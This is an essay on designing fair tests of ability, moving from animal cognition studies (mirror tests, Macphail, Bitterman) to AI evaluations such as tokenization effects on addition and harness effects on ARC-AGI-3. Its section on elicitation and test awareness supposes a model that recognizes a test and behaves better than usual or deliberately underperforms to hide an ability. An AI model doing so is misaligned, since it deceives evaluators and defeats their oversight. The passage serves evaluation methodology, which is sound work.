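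De Waal stressed that the mirror had to be as big as an elephant and within its reach. That is plausible, since elephants have poor eyesight. But the new study also used different elephants, as well as changing the mirror's size and position, so we can't tell which change mattered. One success shows that an elephant can pass, but not that most elephants would pass with a good mirror.

Gibbons also generally fail the mirror test, but there is evidence that they don't care about the mark. Cunningham recounts a study from 2000 in which researchers also put dye on the gibbons' hands, where the animals could see it without a mirror. The gibbons made no attempt to remove it. If they ignore a mark they can see directly, ignoring one in a mirror tells us little about whether they recognize themselves. Researchers testing the cleaner wrasse, a small fish that eats parasites, later used a mark that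 looked like a parasite.

In *Two fallacies in comparisons between humans and non-humans*, Ross (2018) makes the general point with dogs. People don't keep records of all their neighbors' scents, although they have instruments that would let them. A dog that reasoned about people the way people reason about animals might conclude that people are too stupid to keep such records.

#### Self-control and transparent tubes

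Large studies can have the same problem. In a 2014 study, Evan MacLean and colleagues compared self-control in 567 animals from 36 species. In one of the two tasks, each animal first learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The researchers then replaced the tube with a transparent one and recorded whether the animal still went around to the end or bumped into the side while reaching straight for the food. Species with larger brains tended to do better, and absolute brain size predicted scores better than brain size relative to body size.

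An animal could also bump into the tube because it had never encountered anything transparent. Jayden van Horik and colleagues tested this in 2018 with pheasants they had raised under standard conditions. Birds with practice on one transparent obstacle did better on a different one, so they had evidently learned something about transparent things in general. More persistent birds made more errors, and a bird's score on one task was a poor predictor of its score on the other.

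These results show that the score combines self-control with experience and persistence, though they don't show that the original ranking is wrong. Captive apes may well see more glass and plastic than many other animals, which could account for some of the apparent effect of brain size. Using the same tube for every species did not remove this difference in experience.

### Comparing apes with people

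When researchers compare humans with another species, they often assume they know how people would do. The best-known surprise came from a young chimpanzee called Ayumu. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported in 2007 that after seeing five numerals on a screen for about a fifth of a second, he could touch their positions in ascending order once white squares had covered them. He was right about 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for university students.

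Ayumu had trained extensively with numerals and the students had not. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extended practice, and both reached Ayumu's accuracy. Goto also cites a 2010 study in which practiced people matched or exceeded Ayumu, and concludes that the gap came from training rather than from a special ability in chimpanzees. Ayumu's score was still impressive, but after the practice studies it was no longer evidence that people could not do as well.

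Most unequal comparisons have favored people. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a long series of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on problems about space, quantities and causes. On social problems, such as following a gaze or copying a solution, the children succeeded on about three quarters of trials and the apes on about a third. Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence that humans have evolved special social skills.

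David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins objected in 2017 that such comparisons confuse species with upbringing, age and testing conditions. The children had grown up in human families, and the apes in sanctuaries. Researchers often test apes through the mesh of a cage, while children sit in the same room as the experimenter. Many of the social tasks also require the subject to interpret a person's gestures, which children do every day.

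In Herrmann's defense, the same apes did as well as the children on the physical problems, so general discomfort or poor motivation can't explain the gap on the social ones. Upbringing still could, if it affects social tasks more than physical ones. Jamie Russell and colleagues tested this in 2011 by comparing apes from ordinary zoos and laboratories with apes that had grown up in constant communication with people. The apes raised around people did better, especially on communication, and scored about as well as the children in the 2007 study. Few apes have had such an upbringing, so the result is not precise enough to rule out a species difference, but it does show that the 2007 gap can't be attributed to species alone.

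Goto proposes testing people under the same constraints as the animals, with no more instruction or practice. Under those conditions, people sometimes do no better than the animals. In one experiment on causal understanding, the subject uses a tool to get food without dropping it into a hole. Chimpanzees had seemed not to understand the hole, because they avoided it even when it posed no risk to the food. Human adults avoided harmless holes too. In another experiment, pigeons learned to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and then chose correctly between B and D, a pair they had never seen. Adults who had not become aware of the order chose between B and D at chance.

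Given findings like these, failing the test is weak evidence that the ability is missing, since adults who surely have it also fail. The findings don't mean that pigeons reason better than people.

### Control by systematic variation

Researchers can't make two species equal in every respect except the ability under test. They can't make a goldfish exactly as hungry as a rat, for example, or find out how many worms a goldfish values as much as a rat values a food pellet. In the 1960s, the psychologist M. E. Bitterman proposed a way around this, which he called control by systematic variation. The researcher varies hunger instead of trying to equalize it, and checks whether the result changes.

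*The Comparative Analysis of Learning* (Bitterman, 1975) gives an example. Rats that have received food on a random half of trials usually keep responding longer after the food stops than rats that have received it on every trial. African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, did the opposite in one experiment. The fish may have been less hungry than the rats. To test this, the experimenters kept some fish moderately hungry and others much hungrier, and in each group rewarded some fish on every trial and others on only some trials.

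If hunger explained the difference between the species, the pattern should have changed with the level of hunger. But at both levels, the fish that had received food every time kept responding longer. This makes hunger an unlikely explanation, although nobody had made the fish and the rats equally hungry. The researcher then tests the next possible explanation in the same way, such as the effort of responding or the appeal of the reward, and does not conclude that the species learn differently until no other plausible explanation is left.

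Both species need testing under a range of conditions. Bitterman considered the evidence for a real difference strongest when an effect appears in one species under many conditions and fails to appear in the other under equally many. For instance, rats given extra training on a choice sometimes learn to reverse it faster, but more often than not they don't, so he attached little importance to the effect's absence in two experiments with fish.

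The drawback is the number of animals needed. Five variables at three levels each give 3^5 = 243 combinations, so testing eight animals in each would take 1,944 animals for a single species. Bitterman accepted that researchers would have to sample the combinations, starting with the variables that mattered in the species that showed the effect. He also accepted evidence from related species. If an effect is common in mammals but extensive research has failed to find it in goldfish or pigeons, he would need less evidence to believe that turtles lack it too.

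The method also changes what researchers compare. Bitterman was less interested in which species made fewer errors than in whether the same variables affected each species' behavior in the same way. In *What Should Comparative Psychology Compare?*, Innis and Staddon (1989) also argue that the field should compare the mechanisms behind behavior rather than performance.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

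Given these difficulties, Macphail reviewed the experiments on vertebrates and found no convincing evidence that nonhuman species differed in intelligence, either in kind or in degree. He argued that researchers should accept the null hypothesis, that the species do not differ, until someone disproved it. He made an exception for humans, whose advantage he attributed to a specialized capacity for language.

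His argument depends on what he and Bitterman call contextual variables, such as perception, motivation and the movements a task requires. We already know that species differ in these, but researchers are still investigating whether they also differ in intelligence. So when one species does worse than another, researchers should suspect a difference in contextual variables before they infer a difference in intelligence. A contextual variable becomes an auxiliary constraint when it prevents an animal that has the ability from succeeding.

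His main example was goldfish. Rats that have been running for a large reward slow down when the experimenter suddenly cuts it, and run even more slowly than rats that have always had the small reward. This depression effect looks like disappointment. Goldfish that went from 40 worms to 4 carried on as before. Bitterman had inferred that rats learn to expect a particular reward, while goldfish learn only a link between a stimulus and a response.

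Macphail pointed out that the depression effect is unreliable even in rats:

| Rats tested | Reward | Measure | Depression effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats in the original study | Cut from 256 food pellets to 16 | Running speed | Yes |
| Rats in later studies | Changed from strong to weak sugar solution | Running speed | No |
| Rats in later studies | Changed from strong to weak sugar solution | Bar-pressing | Yes |
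| 24 to 25 days old | Milk | Running speed | Yes |
| 24 to 25 days old | Food pellets | Running speed | Marginal |
| 17 days old | Changed from suckling with milk to without | Running speed | No |
| 17 days old | Changed from suckling with milk to without | Time to attach to the nipple | Yes |

If a rat shows the effect when it presses a bar but not when it runs, that is not good evidence that it lacks expectations when running. The effect might likewise have been missing in goldfish because of the choice of reward or measure.

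Bitterman himself provided better evidence in a different experiment. Goldfish first got food for nosing targets that paired a line with a color, such as a horizontal line on red or a vertical line on green. They then saw the lines without the colors and learned that only one line brought food. Finally, they saw the colors without the lines and learned which color brought food. They learned this faster when the rewarded color was the one that had originally appeared with the rewarded line. The fish must therefore have linked the color with the line, a sort of link Bitterman had thought they could not form. The depression effect remained hard to find in goldfish, but that difficulty no longer supported his original explanation.

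### When an excuse becomes a prediction

The main objection to Macphail's hypothesis is that no experiment can refute it. If a species fails a test, a defender can blame the apparatus, and if it fails again with a better apparatus, the defender can suggest that the animal wasn't hungry. No series of experiments can cover every variable, and Macphail never specified how many failures would be enough to reject the hypothesis.

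Thomas, in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, adds that demanding repeated failures is unfair because they are hard to publish. This is a serious problem for Macphail's survey, because if journals rarely print failures, the literature will contain little evidence of differences between species even if there are many. Macphail found no convincing difference in that literature and recommended accepting that there is none, but his finding is only a reason to withhold judgment.

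Some of Macphail's explanations for animals' poor results were testable, and one held up in a good test. In 1981 researchers reported that pigeons did worse than rats in a radial maze, where an animal has to remember which arms it has already emptied of food. They blamed a poor memory for places. Macphail suspected that the maze and the training were at fault. Pigeons in other tasks readily moved on from a place where they had just found food, and ring doves, which are close relatives, did well in a modified maze. In 1985 William Roberts and Nelly Van Veldhuizen made fairly minor changes to the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as the rats in the earlier study.

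Macphail's explanation was more than an excuse because other people could remove the obstacle it proposed. If the pigeons had kept failing in a range of suitable mazes, the explanation would have lost credibility, as the hunger explanation did for the mouthbreeders. By contrast, "something about the test must have been wrong" predicts nothing. None of Cunningham's gibbons learned to dip a stick into a box to reach a liquid reward, and she suggests that low motivation to handle the objects may have held them back. Researchers could test this with a more attractive reward or more interesting tools, but until they do, the failure is poor evidence about what gibbons can learn.

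Researchers can also make a test too easy. In the 1980s Robert Epstein and colleagues got pigeons to push a box under a toy banana and climb on it to peck the banana, much as chimpanzees had done in a famous study of insight. The pigeons had first learned separately to push a box toward a target and to climb on a box and peck. Macphail replied to critics of such experiments that differences from the original task don't prove that pigeons lack the chimpanzees' ability. That is true, but the pigeons' success doesn't prove that they have it either, because the training may have supplied most of the solution. A fair change to a test removes an obstacle without supplying the answer. Delius reports in *Clever pigeons and another hypothesis* that under favorable conditions pigeons can learn to judge whether things are the same or different. This ability counts as a concept only if it carries over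 to things that were not in the training.

*Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020) defends half of Macphail's hypothesis. It finds no differences in kind among nonhuman vertebrates, but argues that species do differ in degree, mainly in how much researchers have to adjust the context before an animal succeeds. If one species solves a problem in almost any apparatus and another only in a carefully designed one, that difference is worth reporting. But it may still reflect how well each species' eyes, limbs and appetites suit laboratory equipment, so researchers would need to try equipment that favors each species before calling it a difference in intelligence.

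## Applying fair-test methods to AI systems

When a language model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or something about the test may have prevented it from showing the ability. Beck would have had much the same problem interpreting a gibbon that ignored the string. Cognitive scientists use two terms from linguistics for this distinction: "competence" for the underlying ability and "performance" for the observed behavior.

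### Performance and competence

In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of native English speakers, who sometimes say "swimmed" or lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses. They know the grammar but run short of attention or memory. By contrast, an English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin doesn't know the language.

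"Knowledge" is an awkward word for a machine. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, instead define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which is close to what evaluators mean by a capability. A student may perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers almost always look for the first kind of mismatch and seldom the second. They suspect the motive is reasonable, since many people are too quick to see human qualities in chatbots.

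Like Macphail's hypothesis about animals, the distinction can excuse any failure unless the defender names an obstacle that an experimenter can remove.

### Firestone's three remedies

The psychologist Firestone collected experiments that removed such obstacles. Most concern image classifiers, which are neural networks that label pictures and sometimes make mistakes no person would make. The experimenters gave the machine a human limitation, gave people a machine's limitation, or gave each a version of the task that suited it.

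Neural networks confidently label some noise images as familiar objects, even though the images look like meaningless patterns to people. One such image shows vertical bars in black, white and gray on a swirling background. AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012, labels it a crossword puzzle. Someone describing the image in their own words would not call it a crossword puzzle, and critics took such errors as evidence that networks see nothing like people do.

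AlexNet can't describe a picture freely and has to choose from a fixed list of labels, such as "school bus", "bagel" and "starfish". It can't answer that something looks a bit like a crossword puzzle but isn't one. Firestone and a colleague, Zhenglong Zhou, gave people the same restriction. They showed each person a noise image with the network's label and one or more others drawn at random from the list, and asked the person to pick the best. People chose the network's label more often than they would have by chance, so part of the strangeness of the network's labels came from having to choose from a fixed list.

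This does not show that people and networks see the images alike. It is much easier to beat chance against a few random labels than to pick the network's label out of a thousand. And a person who picks "crossword puzzle" still knows that the picture isn't one.

Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make a neural network call a cat a dog. The network receives the exact value of every pixel, while human eyes blur fine detail. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues gave several networks a similar limitation by putting a model of the human retina in front of them, then looked for changes that would still fool them. The changes that worked also made the cat look doglike to people, and people who saw the picture only briefly tended to call it a dog.

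The third remedy is to fit the task to each subject. Shimon Ullman and colleagues found that people can recognize an airplane from a small crop of a photograph until the crop shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Networks' accuracy declined gradually, which seemed to be a basic difference. But Ullman's group had chosen the crops by testing people. When Christina Funke and colleagues chose crops by testing networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed just as sharply. People and networks evidently rely on different parts of a picture, but both can show a sharp drop in accuracy.

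Retraining a network is a more doubtful way to make a test fair. When shown a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture, many networks answer "elephant". Robert Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which texture was no guide to the object, and these networks used shape and answered "cat". Firestone counts this as fitting the task to the machine. The result shows that such networks can learn to use shape, but not that the original networks could already use it. Epstein's pigeons raised the same problem because they learned to push a box and climb on it before the test.

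A difference between humans and machines can also remain under fair testing. Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge drawings of abstract shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching or whether one enclosed the other, but they performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Firestone argues that performance constraints don't explain this failure, so it probably reflects a real limit of that kind of network.

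### Anthropofabulation

A fair comparison also needs an accurate account of what people can do. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" in 2013 for the habit of scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of human competence. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), he finds this habit in four common complaints about neural networks: that they need too much data, that tiny changes to an image fool them, that nobody can see how they reach a decision, and that they collect rewards without solving the problem. He replies that people have many of the same faults, including opaque decision-making and a notorious tendency to game rewards.

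Buckner's reply is less convincing for some complaints than for others. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, had played over 100 million games against versions of itself, while Lee could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner argues that people learn from more examples than common sense supposes. That may well be true, but it would have to account for a factor of 2,000. A fault that people share can still be serious, but it doesn't prove that the machine lacks something people have.

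*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a double standard that can affect tests of grammar. Linguists attribute a person's slips to performance and ignore them, but may expect a language model to be nearly perfect before crediting it with grammatical competence. An evaluator could reasonably either forgive slips or count them, as long as the same rule applies to people and models and both take the test under similar conditions.

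In a prominent 2022 comparison, Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models under quite different conditions. The task was to make a verb agree with a distant subject. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", for example, "are" has to agree with "keys", although other nouns and another verb stand between them. People did better than the models on the hardest sentences.

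Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received the sentences with no preparation. He repeated the test with a few examples in the models' prompts. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had seen. A few examples are far too little to teach a model English grammar, so they probably helped by making the task clear. The original gap was therefore poor evidence that the models lacked grammatical competence.

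### Auxiliary constraints, with addition as an example

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always means the ability is missing. They describe three kinds of auxiliary constraints in language models.

A test can impose an extra demand unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. To find out whether a model follows the rules of agreement, an evaluator can ask it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Alternatively, the evaluator can check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that comparing probabilities often gave better results, because the question also requires the model to make explicit judgments about grammar.

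Another constraint is too little computation. A model that fails when it has to answer immediately may succeed when it can write out intermediate steps. The third is interference from memorized answers inside the network. In experiments, small networks trained on a form of addition can learn a general method but still give wrong answers for a while because answers they memorized earlier interfere with it.

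The clearest worked case also comes from addition. Software divides text into chunks called tokens, and a language model receives each token as a single symbol rather than letter by letter. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models, the software divided long numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left, whereas people group digits from the right. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) put commas in the numbers so that the software would also group digits from the right.

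| | First number | Second number | Sum | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without commas | 830 · 208 · 0 | 352 · 945 · 6 | 118 · 315 · 36 | 75.6% | 84.4% |
| With commas | 8 · 302 · 080 | 3 · 529 · 456 | 11 · 831 · 536 | 97.8% | 98.9% |

With commas, each group of digits in this answer is the sum of the matching groups in the two numbers being added: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831, and 8 + 3 = 11. Without commas, the groups don't line up, so the first groups add up to 1,182 but the first group of the answer is 118. The accuracies come from 90 random problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, each preceded by eight solved examples.

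Singh and Strouse tested two other explanations for why commas helped. Commas might make the numbers look more like those in the training data, but unusual separators such as # and $ worked about as well. The extra symbols might also give the model more steps in which to compute, but separators that kept the left-to-right grouping added just as many symbols and did not help. Of the three explanations, only the direction of the grouping fit the results.

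In a larger set of addition problems, GPT-3.5 was about equally accurate with and without commas when the answer was as long as one of the numbers being added. When the answer was longer than both, its accuracy without commas fell to about 8%. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The number of carries, which makes addition harder for people, had no clear effect, so ranking the sums by carries would have missed what made them hard for the model.

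Singh and Strouse also found that GPT-3.5 did nearly as well if it first rewrote the problem with commas itself. So it could remove the obstacle, but didn't do so without prompting.

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, compare this case to early tests of whether dogs can keep track of a hidden object. The dogs seemed unable to, but later research found that the container used to move the reward had distracted them. The evidence about addition is better than most evidence from animals because Singh and Strouse could give the same model the same problems in both formats and change one feature at a time. This is an unusually clean form of Bitterman's systematic variation. Plotnik's group, by contrast, used a different mirror and different elephants at the same time.

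#### When the obstacle may be part of the ability

It isn't always obvious which demands are auxiliary. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABD, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tried the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool such as a code interpreter.

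Millière and Rathkopf point out that people also have to keep track of positions, but find it easier because they can look back at the alphabet. An evaluator can at least test Webb's explanation by supplying a counting tool and seeing whether the gap closes. Whether to excuse a counting failure depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Counting is an obstacle to measuring analogy in general, but someone who needs a system to work unaided with unfamiliar sequences has good reason to care about the failure.

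Evaluators can also misjudge a model that succeeds. Millière and Rathkopf use "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks real competence because it solves a problem differently from people. A general method of addition counts as competence even if no person uses it, but a table of memorized sums does not, because it fails on any sum that isn't in the table. Evaluators can tell which one a model has by testing it on new sums rather than by comparing its method with the human one.

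### Five principles and a test of transitive inference

The most direct attempt to carry over the methods of animal research comes from Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They propose five principles:

1. Look for other explanations of a success, and design controls that could expose them.
2. Vary the materials, to check that the result doesn't depend on one set.
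3. Study how a system fails, as well as how often.
4. Keep claims about behavior separate from claims about the mechanism behind it.
5. Adapt the test to the subject, while noting the subject's limitations.

A study in which macaques judged the number of shapes in a picture illustrates the second principle. A monkey could have succeeded by comparing the total dark area or the size of the shapes, so the experimenters used seven sets of pictures to rule out such shortcuts.

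Rane and colleagues then tried the principles on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with a test of transitive inference, which means concluding that A is bigger than C from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C". In the first experiment, they gave GPT-4o six comparisons that ordered seven items and asked it about every possible pair. The items were animals in order of size, animals in the reverse order, or random strings of characters. The prompts used either the words "bigger than" or the sign ">".

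The second experiment followed a standard procedure for testing animals. On each trial, the model saw two unrelated words, chose one, and learned whether it was correct. The seven words had a hidden order, A to G, and the earlier word in a pair was always correct. At first the model saw only neighbors, such as B and C. It had ten trials of each of the six neighboring pairs and learned each pair within three to five. It then had to choose between words from the middle of the order that it had never seen together, such as B and F.

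| Task for GPT-4o | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Short chains, such as A compared with C | 100% |
| Seven animals in true order of size | 97% |
| Seven random strings | 92% |
| Seven animals in reverse order of size | 78% |
| Seven words in an order learned from feedback | 40% |

*Position* treats the last result as roughly chance, which is 50%. In the first experiment, accuracy was higher for items further apart in the order, as it is for people, pigeons and macaques. Rane and colleagues conclude from the decline in accuracy down the table that GPT-4o lacks a generalizable ability to make transitive inferences.

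The first experiment shows that the ability was unreliable. If GPT-4o had relied only on the stated order, it should have done as well with the reversed animals as with the others. What it had learned about the animals' sizes probably interfered.

The conclusion from the second experiment is more doubtful. In the human version that Goto describes, adults who had not noticed the order also chose between B and D at chance, and nobody infers that adults can't reason transitively. GPT-4o may likewise have learned six separate facts without looking for an order that connected them. Experimenters developed the procedure for animals that can't read, so it may not suit a subject trained almost entirely on text, the kind of mismatch the fifth principle warns about. An evaluator could test this by telling the model that the words have an order, or by letting it reason before it chooses. If it still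 failed, that would be much stronger evidence that it lacks the ability.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, provides a striking recent example of an apparatus effect. The games have no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. A model plays through a harness, which is software that passes it each screen, sends its moves back and determines what it can remember. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public played the games, and that the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it.

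In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The benchmark's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model kept its reasoning and summarized old material instead of dropping it. OpenAI gives only the combined effect, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

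François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, accepted the changes. According to The Decoder, he considers settings fair if they are available to every customer and were not developed for this benchmark. He said that using different settings for different companies may make the comparison unequal, but that this is acceptable as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported.

ARC Prize now reports two scores. With its standard harness, every model gets the same minimal interface and can carry forward only the notes it writes. With the provider adapter, a model can also use memory features its developer built. OpenAI's features preserve the model's hidden reasoning and summarize long histories. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, played the games with both setups at six levels of reasoning effort.

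| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the effort did. Astra's worst score with the adapter was 34 points above its best score without it. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 100% in November 2026, but Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model reached that score only with the special setup.

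GPT-6 Astra's best standard score, 62.7%, measures how well the model learns unfamiliar games when it also has to decide what to write down and rely on its own notes. Note-keeping is a real skill, and ARC Prize believes a future general AI should manage with its own notes. The 99.9% score with the adapter measures how well the model learns the games with the memory it was designed to use. The adapter makes the comparison with people fairer in this respect, since the human players kept their own memories from one move to the next.

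The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is misleading because the adapter preserves what the model has worked out and supplies no solutions. The 62.7% that the article contrasts with Astra's 99.9% also came from a harness, since a model can't play without one. But it would be just as misleading to compare one model's adapter score with another's standard score and attribute the difference to the models.

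Too much help can also make a comparison unfair. In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and it built maze solvers and other tools for individual games. The human players had no such help, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

Human performance on ARC-AGI-3 is also easy to overstate. ARC Prize states that people can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. Both can be true, since different people can fail at different games and finishing a game slowly lowers the score. Treating 100% as the ordinary human score is therefore anthropofabulation.

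### Elicitation and test awareness

An animal may fail a test because it isn't hungry, or because it doesn't care about the mark on its face. A language model's results also depend on how hard the evaluator tries to bring out its best work. This effort is called elicitation, and it includes the prompt, the tools, any extra training and the computing budget. A model may give a short, careless answer because nothing in the prompt asked for a better one. It may also refuse a dangerous request because its developer trained it to, so a refusal isn't evidence that the model lacks the ability.

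Bitterman controlled for hunger by varying it, and evaluators can vary elicitation in the same way. If more effort keeps raising the score, they haven't found the limit. But a score that levels off as effort increases can still rise a long way when something else changes. On the standard harness, raising Astra's effort from low to medium added 21 points, and the next three steps added 16, 4.5 and 3.4. An evaluator who had varied only the effort might have put Astra's ceiling at about 65%, but preserving its reasoning raised the score to 99.9%.

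Test awareness has no close parallel in animals. Clever Hans picked up cues from his questioners without knowing what they were investigating. A capable model may recognize that it is in a test, and may be able to work out the test's purpose and which result would suit it. Recognizing the test might lead it to behave better than it would in ordinary use, or to do worse deliberately if its training or instructions gave it a reason to hide an ability.

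A failure is harder to interpret when a model may be holding back, because it could still fail after evaluators take the usual step of removing obstacles from the test. Evaluators can instead make tests look more like ordinary work, or compare results with and without signs of a test. They can also train the model on correct answers. If its score jumps after very little training, it probably had the ability already. If the jump takes a lot of training, the model may have only just learned it.

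### Is a fair test the right test for danger?

One answer is that evaluators of dangerous capabilities should measure the best performance an attacker could obtain, even if the test is unfair to humans. Someone using a model to attack a computer network won't limit it to human reading speed or a neutral interface. They will pick the best harness they can find, add tools, and pay for as much computation as they can afford. PRO-LONG is unfair to the human players of ARC-AGI-3, but a setup with code and custom tools is much closer to what a capable attacker would use. Relying on a neutral harness risks underestimating what a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol's score almost tripled once it could remember its own reasoning.

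This standard is hard to apply because no evaluator can try every prompt and tool. The best score so far is therefore only a lower bound, and someone may find a better method after the model's release. The best obtainable score also depends on who is trying to get it. Astra's 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, which is a small sum for a government but a large one for most individuals. An evaluator needs to specify the actor's budget, skill and access to the model, including whether they could retrain it.

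There is also a case for using fair tests to assess danger, because most decisions about risk involve a comparison. To claim that a new model is more dangerous than the last, an evaluator has to elicit both models' capabilities equally well. Otherwise, the difference may come from the evaluator getting better at elicitation. To judge how much a model helps amateurs, the evaluator has to compare equally prepared amateurs with and without the model.

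Fair testing also protects against false alarms. A model that passes a multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge by spotting patterns in the answer choices would not be useful in a laboratory. Detecting this requires the kind of control that Pfungst used on Hans.

The two standards suit different questions. Whether a model could enable serious harm depends on the best performance a realistic actor could get from it, so a low score under neutral conditions should not be taken as reassurance. Evaluators need matched conditions to tell whether one system is more capable than another, or whether people still do better. An evaluator can run both kinds of test, as ARC Prize does, and publish the settings and cost of each.

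In a fair test, help should remove an obstacle without supplying any of the answer. In a test for danger, the evaluator can also supply part of the answer, as long as the actor in question could have supplied it. If the evaluator gives a hint that only an expert virologist could write, the result is relevant to the threat from expert virologists but not to the threat from amateurs.

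## Which tasks to sample: ecological validity for animals and machines

Someone has to choose the tasks in even the fairest test. The psychologist Egon Brunswik (1903–1955) thought his colleagues chose tasks carelessly. They sampled people so their results would apply to people in general, but tested everyone on a few situations picked by hand. *Keep it real* recounts that he called this a double standard. He argued that researchers who want to draw conclusions about situations in general have to sample situations as carefully as they sample people.

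Brunswik called his remedy representative design. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers first specify the conditions to which they want to generalize, then specify how the experiment represents those conditions. For example, a study of how well people judge distances outdoors could stop them at random moments of the day and ask how far away whatever is in front of them is. In such scenes, distant things usually look both smaller and hazier. A laboratory experiment that varies size and haze separately removes this correlation.

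Brunswik used "ecological validity" differently, to mean the correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* gives the example of guessing someone's age from gray hair, where the cue's ecological validity is the correlation between gray hair and actual age. This correlation is separate from how much an observer relies on the cue, and people can rely heavily on a poor one.

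Later psychologists confused ecological validity with representative design, and many now call an experiment ecologically valid if it resembles "the real world". Holleman and colleagues object that researchers seldom specify which part of the real world they mean. The term is more useful if it means how well a test's tasks and conditions represent the ones its conclusions are about. Under this definition, an unfamiliar laboratory room is a good place to study how children react to unfamiliar places, and a realistic task is a poor choice if such tasks rarely come up.

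### A task on which fish beat apes

Cleaner wrasse, which also took the mirror test, eat parasites off the skin of larger "client" fish. Clients that live nearby have to wait, but visitors can go to another cleaner, so a cleaner that serves the visitor first can eat from both.

Salwiczek, Prétôt and colleagues (2012), in *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans*, turned this into a laboratory task. Each animal saw two plates that looked different but held the same food. If it ate from the "ephemeral" plate first, it could then eat from the "permanent" one too, but if it started with the permanent plate, the experimenter took the ephemeral one away. Each animal had 100 trials, in sessions of ten, to learn to start with the ephemeral plate. For most animals, passing required nine correct choices in one session, or a slightly lower rate over two or three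 sessions in a row. The plates then swapped roles, and the animals had another 100 trials to learn the reversal.

| Group | Animals | Learned the task | Learned the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult cleaner wrasse | 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Juvenile cleaner wrasse | 7 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Chimpanzees | 4 | 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Orangutans | 4 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Capuchin monkeys | 8 | 0 | 7 of 8 |

The adult fish needed a median of 45 trials. None of the capuchins or orangutans learned the task in the first 100 trials, but all the capuchins and three of the orangutans learned it after the experimenters made it easier, for example by shortening the waits between trials. Those animals then tried the reversal. The procedure may have caused the apes' poor results on the reversal, because they became frustrated and began hitting or grabbing the trays.

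The task is hard because the first bite is the same whichever plate the animal chooses, so the animal has to connect its first choice with a second meal that may or may not follow. Adult cleaner fish interact with clients more than 2,000 times a day, and in one field study they had to choose between a visiting client and a resident one more than twice an hour. The primates had grown up in captivity and were fed several times a day, so their food had rarely disappeared.

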